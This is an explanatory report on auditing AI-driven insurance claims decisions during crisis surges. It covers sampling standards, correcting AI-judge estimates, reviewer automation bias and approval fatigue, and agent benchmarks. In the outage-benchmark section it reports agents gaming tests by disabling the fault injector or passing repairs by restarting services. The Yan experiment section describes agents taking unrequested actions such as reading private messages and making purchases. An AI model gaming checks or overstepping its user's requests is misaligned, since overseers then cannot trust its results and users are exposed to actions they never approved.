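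Vandenbemden (2026), in *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1*, traces the current international standard, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), back to this military series. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* gives the same thresholds for tightening inspection, returning to normal and stopping. The 2026 edition also lets inspectors skip some randomly chosen lots from producers with consistently good quality. The military and ISO standards both cover records and administrative procedures as well as goods, so an insurer could treat each hour's automated decisions on one type of claim as a lot.

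Tightened inspection often lowers the number of defective items allowed without increasing the number checked. Suppose inspectors check 125 items from each lot and accept the lot if they find no more than three defective. Under tightened inspection, the limit might be two. A lot with 4 per cent of its items defective would then pass 12 per cent of the time instead of 26 per cent. More lots fail as a result, and somebody has to sort out the rejected ones.

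Organisations in a crisis often loosen their checks instead, as the US did in 2020 when it temporarily suspended its random audit of unemployment benefits. They do it because reviewers are scarce, which the factory rules don't account for. But those rules allow less inspection only after a run of good results under steady conditions, and a system that has just started to receive storm claims has neither. Under the 1989 rules, an irregular flow of work is enough to end reduced inspection, even if nobody has found a defect.

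The comparison with factories has limits. A manufacturer can keep a rejected lot in a warehouse, while an insurer that stops automated payments leaves people waiting for money. ISO also says its scheme puts "economic and psychological pressure" on the producer to maintain quality. A software vendor may respond to that pressure but could struggle to fix a claims system within ten days.

### Combining human and machine judgments

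Human checks are slow, so an insurer might have a second AI system judge all 45,000 of the day's decisions, but using its verdicts without correcting for its errors is dangerous. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) tested AI judges that compared pairs of language models. When a judge was substantially biased, the 90 per cent confidence intervals calculated from its uncorrected verdicts never contained the true value.

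Prediction-powered inference corrects the machine's verdicts with a small random sample of human checks:

estimated error rate = machine's rate for all decisions + average of (human verdict − machine verdict) in the sample

Suppose the AI judge marks 14 per cent of the 45,000 decisions as wrong. People re-examine 500 of the decisions, chosen at random, and find that 10 per cent are wrong, while the judge had marked 15 per cent of them as wrong. The judge therefore overstates the error rate by about 5 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 14 − 5 = 9 per cent.

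The gain in precision depends on how often the judge agrees with people. If they disagree on 35 of the 500 claims, the margin of error is 2.3 points, compared with 2.6 for the human checks alone. If they disagree on only 10, the margin falls to about 1.3 points, as good as more than 2,000 human checks. A judge that tends to miss the same errors as the system it is checking will help much less.

Active inference also chooses which cases people should check. A case is more likely to be selected when the machine's verdict seems less certain, and the human corrections are weighted as in stratified sampling. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) uses an optimised version of this method to compare rates of enlarged hearts between age groups in chest X-rays. The method was as precise as random selection with nearly three times as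 many labels.

A machine may be confident and wrong. Some of its wrong verdicts then have a tiny chance of being selected for checking, and when one is selected, its huge weight throws the estimate off. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) shows that this can make active inference less precise than uniform random sampling. It proposes blending the two, moving towards uniform sampling when the uncertainty scores look unreliable. *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, 2026) tested another adaptive method on eight datasets and also found that extra adaptivity sometimes made estimates less precise than those from simpler methods.

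Under distribution shift, prediction-powered inference still gives an unbiased estimate if people check a random sample of current storm claims, but the margin of error grows as the judge becomes less accurate. Active inference also stays unbiased if the insurer knows every claim's chance of selection, although its estimates may become very erratic. The blended version should fall back towards ordinary random sampling, which is probably the safest choice in the first days of a storm.

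Neither method is safe if the human labels come from before the storm. Suppose the insurer keeps subtracting 5 points from the judge's error rate because the judge used to overstate it, but the judge now misses most mistakes on flood claims. If the judge reports 14 per cent, the insurer estimates 9, but the true rate could be 20. Checking more of the old claims wouldn't help. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that its own diagnostics would not detect bias from this kind of mismatch.

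Researchers are working on corrections for this shift. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) proposes estimators for cases where the labelled and unlabelled inputs differ, and notes that earlier estimators lacked a general, well-founded way to handle them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) offers a correction that stays unbiased under shift if an assumption about the judge holds. An insurer would need fresh human checks to find out whether that assumption held for storm claims.

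*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses fresh labels to raise an alarm when errors increase. In one test, the method monitored a small language model that answered questions, using one answer with a true label and 15 with machine labels at each step. Harder questions began at step 200, and the average error rate passed the allowed limit at step 280. Using both kinds of label, the method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for the true labels alone. In a similar test on images, a method that used no true labels never raised an alarm.

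Part of the delay comes from averaging over all the decisions since monitoring began. If a system has run for 100 days with a 5 per cent error rate and the limit is 7 per cent, the average takes 25 days to reach the limit after the error rate jumps to 15 per cent. An insurer could avoid this by restarting the average when a storm begins.

### Rare errors, mistaken reviewers and changing rates

Random samples are poor at finding rare disasters. By the arithmetic in *Comprehension Audits*, 17 audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure when a quarter of cases fail. When 1 per cent fail, the same chance takes 459 audits. If one decision in 10,000 is catastrophic, a sample of 865 has only an 8 per cent chance of including one, and a 95 per cent chance would take about 30,000 checks. The Department of Defense likewise rules out using its sampling plans for defect rates measured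 in parts per million. To catch errors this rare, an insurer has to rely on targeted checks, such as reviewing every payment above a certain size.

Most of these methods also treat the human verdict as correct. Suppose reviewers spot 80 per cent of wrong decisions and mark 5 per cent of correct ones as wrong. If the true error rate is 10 per cent, the audit then gives 12.5 per cent. If a storm doubles the true rate to 20 per cent, but tired reviewers now spot just half of the wrong decisions, the audited rate rises only to 14 per cent.

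A larger sample doesn't remove this bias. AI assistance may not either, since *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) argues that managers can't assume that labels are good when the people labeling have AI help and nobody can observe their effort. A second, independent review of some of the audited claims would at least show how often reviewers disagree.

A single error rate for the whole storm can also hide a change within it. An average of 10 per cent over ten days could mean 5 per cent in the first half and 15 per cent in the second. If the insurer spreads 865 checks evenly over the storm, or about 86 a day, each day's estimate has a margin of error of more than 6 points. Estimating every day's rate to within 2 points would take about 865 checks a day, nearly three-quarters of the team's capacity.

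## Experiments on human reviewers under time pressure

Reviewers can keep up with their queue and still miss errors that many organisations depend on them to catch. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites the MAP study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74 per cent of which relied primarily on human evaluation. For decades before such agents existed, psychologists had studied how people, mostly pilots and control-room operators, supervise machines.

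### Automation bias and complacency

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed that older research. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice instead of looking for other evidence. It leads to errors of commission, where someone follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the machine raised no alert. Complacency is poor monitoring of a machine that usually works. The review found both problems in experts and novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias.

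Complacency appeared when people had other tasks to do by hand at the same time. Checking takes time away from such tasks and may rarely find an error. Suppose an agent's recommendations are right 99 times in 100 and each takes five minutes to check. A reviewer who never misses an error will find about one in eight hours of checking, while every phone call answered in that time helps a policyholder. Reminding the reviewer to be careful doesn't reduce the other work. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* notes that automation bias and complacency both tend to increase with workload, and that users often knowingly choose to rely on imperfect automation.

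People also miss rare errors more often than common ones. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reports that people get worse at noticing infrequent, unpredictable signals over a long watch, and that operators tend to overtrust highly reliable systems. *Flow-by-Flow* concludes that checking an AI system's output can take more resources as the system improves. In a surge, errors may suddenly become common, but reviewers will probably still have the habits they formed when almost all the output was right.

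According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, clinicians are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable and when they are doing several tasks at once or nearing the end of a shift. If the system then meets an unfamiliar kind of case, it may confidently report a low risk of cancer, and a busy clinician may stop considering alternatives.

Estimates of how much reviewers miss depend heavily on the standard of comparison. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a five-country study in which clinicians found errors in 6.2 per cent of AI-written medical notes and an automated reviewer found them in 24.4 per cent of the same notes. The automated reviewer may have flagged some things a clinician would reasonably accept. In another study the paper cites, changing the criterion lowered an automated judge's measured error rate on 100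 notes from 35 to 9 per cent.

### Busy hospitals and hurried patent examiners

Researchers can study workload outside the laboratory in hospitals, because patient numbers rise and fall for reasons the staff don't control. KC and Terwiesch (2009), in *The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety*, analysed the records of 2,740 heart and chest surgery patients at a US teaching hospital. Stays averaged 13 days but were more than two days shorter when the unit was 10 per cent fuller. This short-run pressure had no statistically significant effect on deaths in the hospital.

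A long busy period had the opposite effect on speed. Patients stayed about six hours longer for each percentage point by which the unit's load had exceeded its norm over the previous week. Ten points of this overwork was associated with a rise of about 2.2 percentage points in the risk of dying in hospital, which averaged 6.8 per cent.

KC and Terwiesch also studied 17,000 trips by the porters who move patients around the hospital. Porters worked about 3 per cent faster when load rose by 20 per cent. The hospital kept no record of patients taken to the wrong place, so nobody could tell whether the faster trips were worse. An insurer that tracks only claims closed per hour would also be unable to tell whether faster work was worse.

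Workload can also change what people record. *Physician Workload and Hospital Reimbursement* (Powell, Savin and Savva, 2012) found that busier physicians in the trauma department of a large urban hospital gave fewer patients a "high-severity" status, and the hospital earned less per patient. Such records would make poor labels for a system that learns from its reviewers.

The clearest evidence that time pressure changes decisions comes from the US Patent Office. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) followed individual examiners through promotions, some of which cut the time allowed per application by 10 to 15 per cent. The data covered more than a million applications. Supervisors generally assign these at random within a technology group, so promoted examiners did not receive easier ones.

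Frakes and Wasserman found that as patent examiners' time fell by roughly half, the share of applications they granted rose by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points. Examiners searched less for earlier inventions and issued fewer obviousness rejections, which take especially long to prepare. Inventors were also less likely to win matching patents in Europe and Japan, where offices spend more on each application. This suggests many of the extra grants were mistakes.

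Examiners erred towards approval because US law presumes that an application is valid, so an examiner who can't state a reason for rejection must grant the patent. A benefits office that requires claimants to prove their eligibility has the opposite default, so hurried staff there might wrongly deny more claims, although the patent data can't confirm this. Patent examiners also had much more time, averaging 19 hours per application compared with 15 minutes for the loan reviews of 2020.

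### Checking the work of AI agents

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 programmers each to write six short Python functions with the help of a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning that the code passed the automatic checks but broke a less obvious requirement or failed on unusual inputs. Participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

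Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a manager could not have found the bad reviews by asking people how sure they were. Time spent was a better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where participants fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Because some of the extra time went on the repair itself and the experiment set no deadlines, we can't use these results to estimate how many more defects a hurried programmer would miss.

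Supervising several agents at once is closer to the divided attention in the older experiments. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology firm ran three web tasks at the same time. Of the 31 completed attempts, 16 ended in a wrong result. One participant believed a log that listed three items added to a food order, when the browser showed only two. Nobody did the tasks one at a time for comparison, so the researchers could not separate the effect of multitasking from the difficulty of the tasks.

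### Approval fatigue

Mitchell and colleagues describe approval fatigue as the point at which users facing repeated requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that approval of individual actions is already under strain, and that Google DeepMind researchers anticipate attacks designed to wear reviewers down.

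Some users turn approval requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of file damage involving agents. In 80 of them, users had switched on a mode that approves everything, because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. The sample includes only reports of damage, so it can't be used to estimate how often automatic approval goes well.

The longest record of approval habits comes from software projects. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who made 11,429 reviews of agents' code over seven months. They put each person's reviews in order and divided them into tenths:

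| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Reviewers may have approved more agent-written code because it improved, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of its quality. They favour habituation as the explanation because the reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less. The typical wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of each person's record to 13.5 hours in the second, which suggests a growing backlog. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

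Other researchers interpret such patterns more cautiously. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also found signs of habituation in how people reviewed AI code, but the language of their reviews did not deteriorate. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) notes that experience could improve decisions if people learn to follow a tool more when it is right and less when it is wrong. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, repeated approval might reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. A rising approval rate is hard to interpret unless someone later checks which approvals were mistakes.

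If too many requests cause the problem, fewer requests should help. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. The participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

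One group had to approve or reject every action. They spent about 8 seconds on each and approved 40 per cent of the unrequested ones. For a second group, an AI model allowed 8 actions and referred the other 10 to the participants, including all 7 unrequested ones. These participants spent about 12 seconds on each referred action but still approved 46 per cent of the unrequested ones. The third group set rules in advance, mostly told the agent to ask, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions it asked about. Some of these approvals were harmless, since most people were happy for the agent to phone the airport and confirm a flight. Even so, cutting the number of approval requests did not make people stricter about those that remained.

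### Explanations and displays of evidence

An explanation can persuade a reviewer without helping them find the error. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations made participants rely more on a model's answers, whether they were right or wrong. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or its explanation contained visible inconsistencies.

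Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a display that set out a task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. In a test with 12 people, participants found errors faster with the display, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy barely improved. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Many who accepted a wrong answer said the agent's process looked reasonable.

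Better evidence did help in an experiment by Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. They asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each from an agent, half of them unsafe. In one example, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor summary totals only, but the file it wanted to send contained raw invoices. Each volunteer saw one of four displays:

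| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The description and the exact details | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a log in time order | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

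Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of organising it is less certain. The adjusted difference between the last two displays was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, but the 95 per cent interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

Reviewers took twice as long with the organised evidence, the best display, as with the short description, the simplest. At the median times, a reviewer could handle about 108 requests an hour with the organised evidence and 221 with the short description. Suppose 221 requests arrive every hour in a surge and half are unsafe. A reviewer using the short description would get through them all but approve about 61 unsafe ones. One using the organised evidence would approve only 13 unsafe requests but leave 113 requests unread. The slower display is much safer if the agent has to wait for an answer. But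 if unread requests go ahead automatically, another 56 unsafe ones get through, bringing the total to 69, more than with the short description.

### Experience and setting priorities

Overload doesn't always impair people's judgement. The surgical unit in KC and Terwiesch's study handled short bursts of extra work with no significant rise in hospital deaths. Skilled reviewers seem to do better with agents. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of silent defects and beginners 17 per cent, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Frequent use of AI agents made no difference, which suggests that knowledge of the work matters more than familiarity with the tool.

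Feedback may also help. Participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28 to 51 per cent in the next three. Every participant got this feedback, so the improvement could have come from practice instead. The result still gives some reason to hope that Parasuraman and Manzey's finding about simple practice does not rule out learning from specific mistakes.

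A visible failure also seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task in which the automatic checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

Experienced staff also cope by deciding what can wait. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed regular AI users, who said they checked important work more closely and let minor work through. This is a sensible use of scarce time if reviewers can tell which cases matter. A surgeon can see that a patient is getting worse, but an agent's silent defect looks like finished work, so reviewers may not know which cases need attention.

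*Past the Point of Speeding Up* found that hospital staff could compensate for high occupancy with extra effort only up to a point, after which patients' stays grew longer again. It estimated that flexible staffing could have saved the hospitals studied up to $138 million over 23 months. The type of staff matters too. In an emergency department study reported by Emory Business, each additional patient per nurse slowed service by 17 per cent, compared with 1.4 per cent for each additional patient per attending physician. Similarly, an insurer could hire more claims reviewers and still be short of the surveyors who inspect the houses.

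### Letting the machine do more as workload rises

In adaptive automation, the machine takes over more tasks when the person is overloaded and hands them back when the pressure eases. The idea developed largely in aviation, where a pilot may have a few very busy minutes in a long flight.

The system needs a trigger for the change. An event such as a hurricane warning is simple to use, but it doesn't show whether the reviewers are struggling or whether the software is still accurate. Designers have also proposed measuring a person's performance or physical signs of strain. Dissanayake and colleagues found that heart and breathing measurements from a smartwatch did not distinguish the tasks where programmers fixed a silent defect from those where they missed it, and that eye movements were not a reliable guide either. Time on the task and pauses in typing were more useful, so an insurer might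 learn more from a sudden fall in review times than from its reviewers' heart rates.

Yan's experiment partially tests handing over work, because the AI model took over 8 of the 18 decisions from the second group. But it chose which decisions to take over based on the action, and would have chosen the same ones for a rested user and an exhausted one. OpenAI's Operator agent worked similarly. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, it asked users to confirm actions with real-world consequences, required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks. Neither case shows what happens when an AI system is given more authority as its supervisor's workload grows.

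Handing claims over to software could be dangerous in a crisis, because the surge that overwhelms an insurer's reviewers may also make its software less reliable. The insurer could hand over only the types of claim on which it has recently checked the software, but it would still need people to do the checking.

### From short experiments to long emergencies

None of these experiments put reviewers through a real crisis. Participants took about 11 minutes on average in Yan's experiment and about 20 in the one by Hossain and colleagues. Both experiments varied what people saw or had to decide, but not how much time they had. KC and Terwiesch come closer to studying prolonged strain, but their measure of overwork covers only the previous seven days, while staff may handle claims from a major hurricane for months.

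The experiments also made mistakes unusually common. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were unsafe, and two-thirds of the agent's programs in *Looks Fine to Me* had a defect. If people miss more errors when errors are rare, they would probably do worse in an ordinary week than these results imply.

These studies also did not test temporary staff alongside experienced reviewers, although an insurer may borrow people from other departments or hire them for a few weeks after a storm. The weak results for beginner programmers are a reason for concern, but they come from six people writing Python in a laboratory and are a poor basis for predicting how a call-centre worker would judge flood claims weeks into a disaster.

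## Tests of AI agents on unfamiliar cases and simulated outages

The agent's own error rate matters more when reviewers miss errors. An agent might need 20 steps to settle a storm claim, from reading the letter to working out the payment. If every step has to be right and mistakes are independent, the chance of a correct result is the success rate per step raised to the 20th power.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps |
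|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 98% | 82% | 67% | 45% |

If a storm lowers an agent's success rate per step from 99.5 to 98 per cent, the share of 20-step claims that go wrong rises from about 10 to 33 per cent. If the unfamiliar claims also take twice as many steps, more than half go wrong. An agent that catches and corrects half its own mistakes would raise its success rate per step from 98 to 99 per cent.

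### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent that gets a task right 80 per cent of the time has a 99.8 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in four independent tries, but only a 41 per cent chance of succeeding in all four. Researchers call the first measure pass@4 and the second pass^4.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests models on questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Its 544 questions form 136 families of four close variants. To pass a family, a model has to answer all four variants correctly on four tries each, for 16 correct answers in all.

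| Model | Right on a single try | Right all 16 times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models scored 96 to 98 per cent on a single try but averaged 86 per cent on the stricter measure. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been independent, it would have passed only about 70 per cent of the families. It did better because its errors were concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong, and the other half from questions that it got right on only some tries.

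In most of the families that a leading model failed, only one variant gave it trouble, and failing one variant only weakly predicted failing the others. An insurer that checked an agent's decision on one flooded house therefore couldn't assume that the agent would decide correctly on the house next door. Different models tended to fail on the same variant. In one family, 15 of the 18 models got the same variant wrong. This is another reason to doubt that a second AI system would be a good check on the first.

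About 73 per cent of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, and more reasoning helped little. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its score on the stricter measure rose from 55 to 98 per cent on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 67 to 70 per cent on visual tasks. That could matter to an insurer whose agent assesses photographs of damage.

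Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so models would probably score higher on everyday questions. People working without calculators or other tools got 91 per cent of the original questions right on one try, but nobody tested whether they could do as well over 16 tries. The models also worked without tools and gave single answers, so the scores don't measure how agents perform on long tasks.

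### Refunds, failing tools and reworded requests

Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on work closer to insurance. On τ-bench, a simulation of airline customer service, agents talked to customers and changed bookings or issued refunds. Each agent attempted each of 26 tasks five times. Every model, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, often succeeded on one run of a task and failed on another. Smaller models were frequently as consistent as larger ones. The most common rule violation was a wrong charge or refund.

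The original set had 50 tasks, but Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 because earlier researchers had found mistakes in them, such as wrong answer keys. On the full set, agents looked more overconfident than they were because some of their confident, correct answers were marked wrong.

Rabanser and colleagues also made tools fail at random 20 per cent of the time, with faults such as timeouts and login errors. Most models did nearly as well as before. Their performance varied much more when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing the meaning. After a flood, thousands of people will describe similar losses in different words, so sensitivity to wording may matter more than an occasional timeout.

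The tool test was milder than a regional outage. If each call fails independently one time in five, three calls in a row will all fail less than 1 per cent of the time, so retrying usually works. In an outage, the policy database could be down all day, and retrying wouldn't help.

Good results in one kind of work may not carry over to another. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, reported that GPT-5.5 ranked first in customer service on EnterpriseOps-Gym, a benchmark of office work, but 20th of 28 on the benchmark's Teams tasks.

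### How outage benchmarks work

Researchers use online services to stage small crises for AI agents. They break part of a service on purpose, or use records of a real failure, and the agent has to find the cause and, in some tests, repair the fault. Engineers call this work "site reliability engineering."

OpenRCA tests agents on records from 335 real failures. An agent must search logs, performance measurements and traces, which follow requests through the service, and then name the cause and when it began. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) reports that the best model originally solved about 11 per cent of the cases. Some of the difficulty may remain as models improve, because *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) cites an analysis of five models in which the most common kinds of error persisted in the more capable ones.

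Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) also uses saved records, with 59 incidents and three attempts at each. In one incident, customers can't reach a website because a network rule blocks it, and the agent has to name that rule. An agent that misses any true cause scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the share of its answers that are true causes, so naming one true cause and one false one earns 50 per cent. Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47 per cent in May. By late November, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* page listed GPT-5.6 Sol first with 56.2 per cent, followed by Step 5 Preview with 55.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 52.5.

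Saved records can't show whether a repair would work, so AIOpsLab runs a live service and scores an agent separately on detecting, locating, explaining and repairing a fault. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents could cheat in AIOpsLab and the original ITBench by finding the program that injected the fault and switching it off. It also reports that restarting parts of the service was enough to pass 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems.

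The SREGym benchmark has 90 problems, including wrong network settings, buggy code and failing disks, and it hides the fault injector from the agent. The agent can read logs, measurements and traces, and can run commands that change the service. It first submits a written diagnosis. A language model grades the diagnosis with nine yes-or-no questions, and the agent needs a yes on at least seven. Software then checks whether the agent has removed the fault and whether the service has recovered.

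Claude Code with the model Sonnet 4.6 had the best end-to-end result in Clark and colleagues' tests, correctly diagnosing and repairing the fault in 61 per cent of runs. By October, Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Introducing Devin Oncall* that their agent had reached 100 per cent on a version of the tests called SREGym-Lite. Agents can now solve staged outages that they failed to solve earlier in the year, so the older scores are poor evidence of what the best agents can do.

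An agent can repair a service without understanding the fault. In Clark and colleagues' tests without distracting events, agents that had given a wrong diagnosis still repaired the service 22 to 62 per cent of the time. Some matched a familiar symptom to a familiar remedy, while others kept trying until something worked. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) reports that in about 30 per cent of cases GPT-5 named the right cause without collecting the evidence to confirm it, and *DataTrace* (2026) notes a similar finding from OpenRCA's successor. In a claims office, an agent that guessed correctly on ordinary claims could fail when a storm changed the usual link between symptom and cause.

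### New kinds of fault and distracting alerts

Clark and colleagues compared three groups of problems. They took the first from earlier benchmarks, gave the second similar faults in different software, and reserved the third for kinds of failure that the earlier benchmarks lacked. The table shows how often each agent both diagnosed and repaired the problem:

| Agent and model | From earlier benchmarks | Similar faults | New kinds of failure |
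|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 61% | 71% | 28% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 59% | 18% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 58% | 61% | 15% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 28% | 33% | 10% |

The agents handled new software about as well as familiar software, but did much worse on new kinds of failure. Novelty may not explain the whole drop, because those problems were probably also harder. There were only 13 of them, each run three times.

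In one simulated outage, a disk sometimes returned errors when software tried to read it. Stratus and Claude Code blamed the application every time and never proposed checking the disk. Another involved a retry storm, in which requests time out and the software sends them all again, so the service stays overloaded even after the original cause is gone. No agent identified both settings that combined to cause such a failure.

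Clark and colleagues also ran the problems with brief, harmless disturbances, such as an unrelated program restarting. Every agent made fewer correct diagnoses, with Claude Code falling from 73 to 63 per cent and Codex from 70 to 59 per cent. Agents tended to pursue the first plausible anomaly, and some found evidence of the real cause but dismissed it because it didn't fit. Repairs were less affected, except for Stratus with Sonnet 4.6, which fell from 79 to 61 per cent. On the 13 new kinds of failure, Claude Code did better with the disturbances than without, which suggests that results from such a small group vary a lot by chance.

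### Sixty faults in an hour

Most outage benchmarks inject one fault at a time. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) instead injected about 60 faults into a live service over an hour, at a rate that rose fourfold. On average, about six faults were active at once, with as many as 11 at the peak. In one of its three services, 76 per cent of the alerts could have come from more than one active fault.

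The agent started a new round every two minutes. In each round, it had up to 110 seconds to work and could consult its earlier notes. For each fault, it had to link the alerts to an incident, locate the cause and make a repair, in that order. Each stage was worth a third of the credit.

The best system, Keep-agent with Kimi K2.5, scored 41.3 out of 100. It used fixed rules to group alerts and called the model once per round. A program with no language model came second with 33.5. Keep-agent linked 78 per cent of faults to an incident and located 49 per cent, but repaired fewer than 2 per cent. No system repaired more than 2.4 per cent.

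Part of the reason was that each fault lasted only 4 to 12 minutes, which gave an agent roughly two to six rounds to repair it. In one run, Claude Code found the service that had received a faulty update but tried three other changes before reversing the update, and by then it was too late for the repair to count.

Four of the systems left users with 24 to 51 per cent more failed or slow requests when running on Kimi K2.5 than if nobody had intervened. The same four reduced the disruption when running on GPT-5.6 Luna. Tian and colleagues tested only these two models and spent less than $8 on each run, so stronger models might do much better.

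They also tried one simple agent, ReAct with Kimi K2.5, under lighter loads:

| Faults in the run | Score out of 100 | Faults fully handled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 38.9 | 16.7% |
| 10 | 34.8 | 6.7% |
| About 60 | 25.4 | 0% |

The shorter runs differed in other ways, including how often the agent worked, so the decline can't be attributed to load alone. In the full run, the agent's reports rose from about 4 to 36 a round as faults accumulated, but it took few actions. At one round every two minutes, 36 reports a round is more than 1,000 an hour. Some were probably updates to earlier reports, but an engineer could hardly read them all.

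A claims agent may cope better with volume because it can process each claim in a separate session and doesn't tire. Volume would matter more if the sessions shared a slow database or a fixed computing capacity, or if claims affected each other, as when several policies cover one building.

### Whether an agent knows when to defer

A rule that sends claims to a human when the agent's confidence is below a threshold works in a storm only if that confidence falls when the agent's accuracy does. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds on about 80 per cent of the tasks to which it gives 80 per cent confidence. It discriminates well if it is usually more confident on tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. An agent that is right on 80 per cent of claims and always 80 per cent confident is perfectly calibrated, but reviewers couldn't use its scores to choose which claims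 to check.

Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their own confidence after each task. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination had generally improved on the customer-service tasks but not on GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks that involve web pages and files. Some of the newest models showed worse discrimination on GAIA than their predecessors.

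Both properties declined modestly on GAIA's harder tasks, although models varied considerably. These results give some idea of how a storm might affect agents, but hard claims and unfamiliar claims aren't always the same ones. A rating given after the task is also too late for an insurer if the agent has already sent the money.

Kelly and colleagues found that Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39 per cent of the wrong answers examined, compared with 14 per cent for Google's and 7 per cent for OpenAI's. The researchers didn't check how often the models hedged correct answers, so a reviewer can't assume that a hedged answer is more likely to be wrong. In 8 per cent of wrong answers, the model had answered a familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise. A claims agent with the same habit might treat an unusual flood claim as a burst-pipe claim without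 expressing doubt.

Several of these tests give no credit for deferring. On ITBench-AA, an agent that gives no answer scores zero, the same as one that names the wrong cause. An agent that left an SREGym problem to an engineer would fail it, and *Humanity's First Exam* counts refusals as failures. Developers tuning an agent for such tests would have a reason to make it guess.

### What a test of a crisis surge would need

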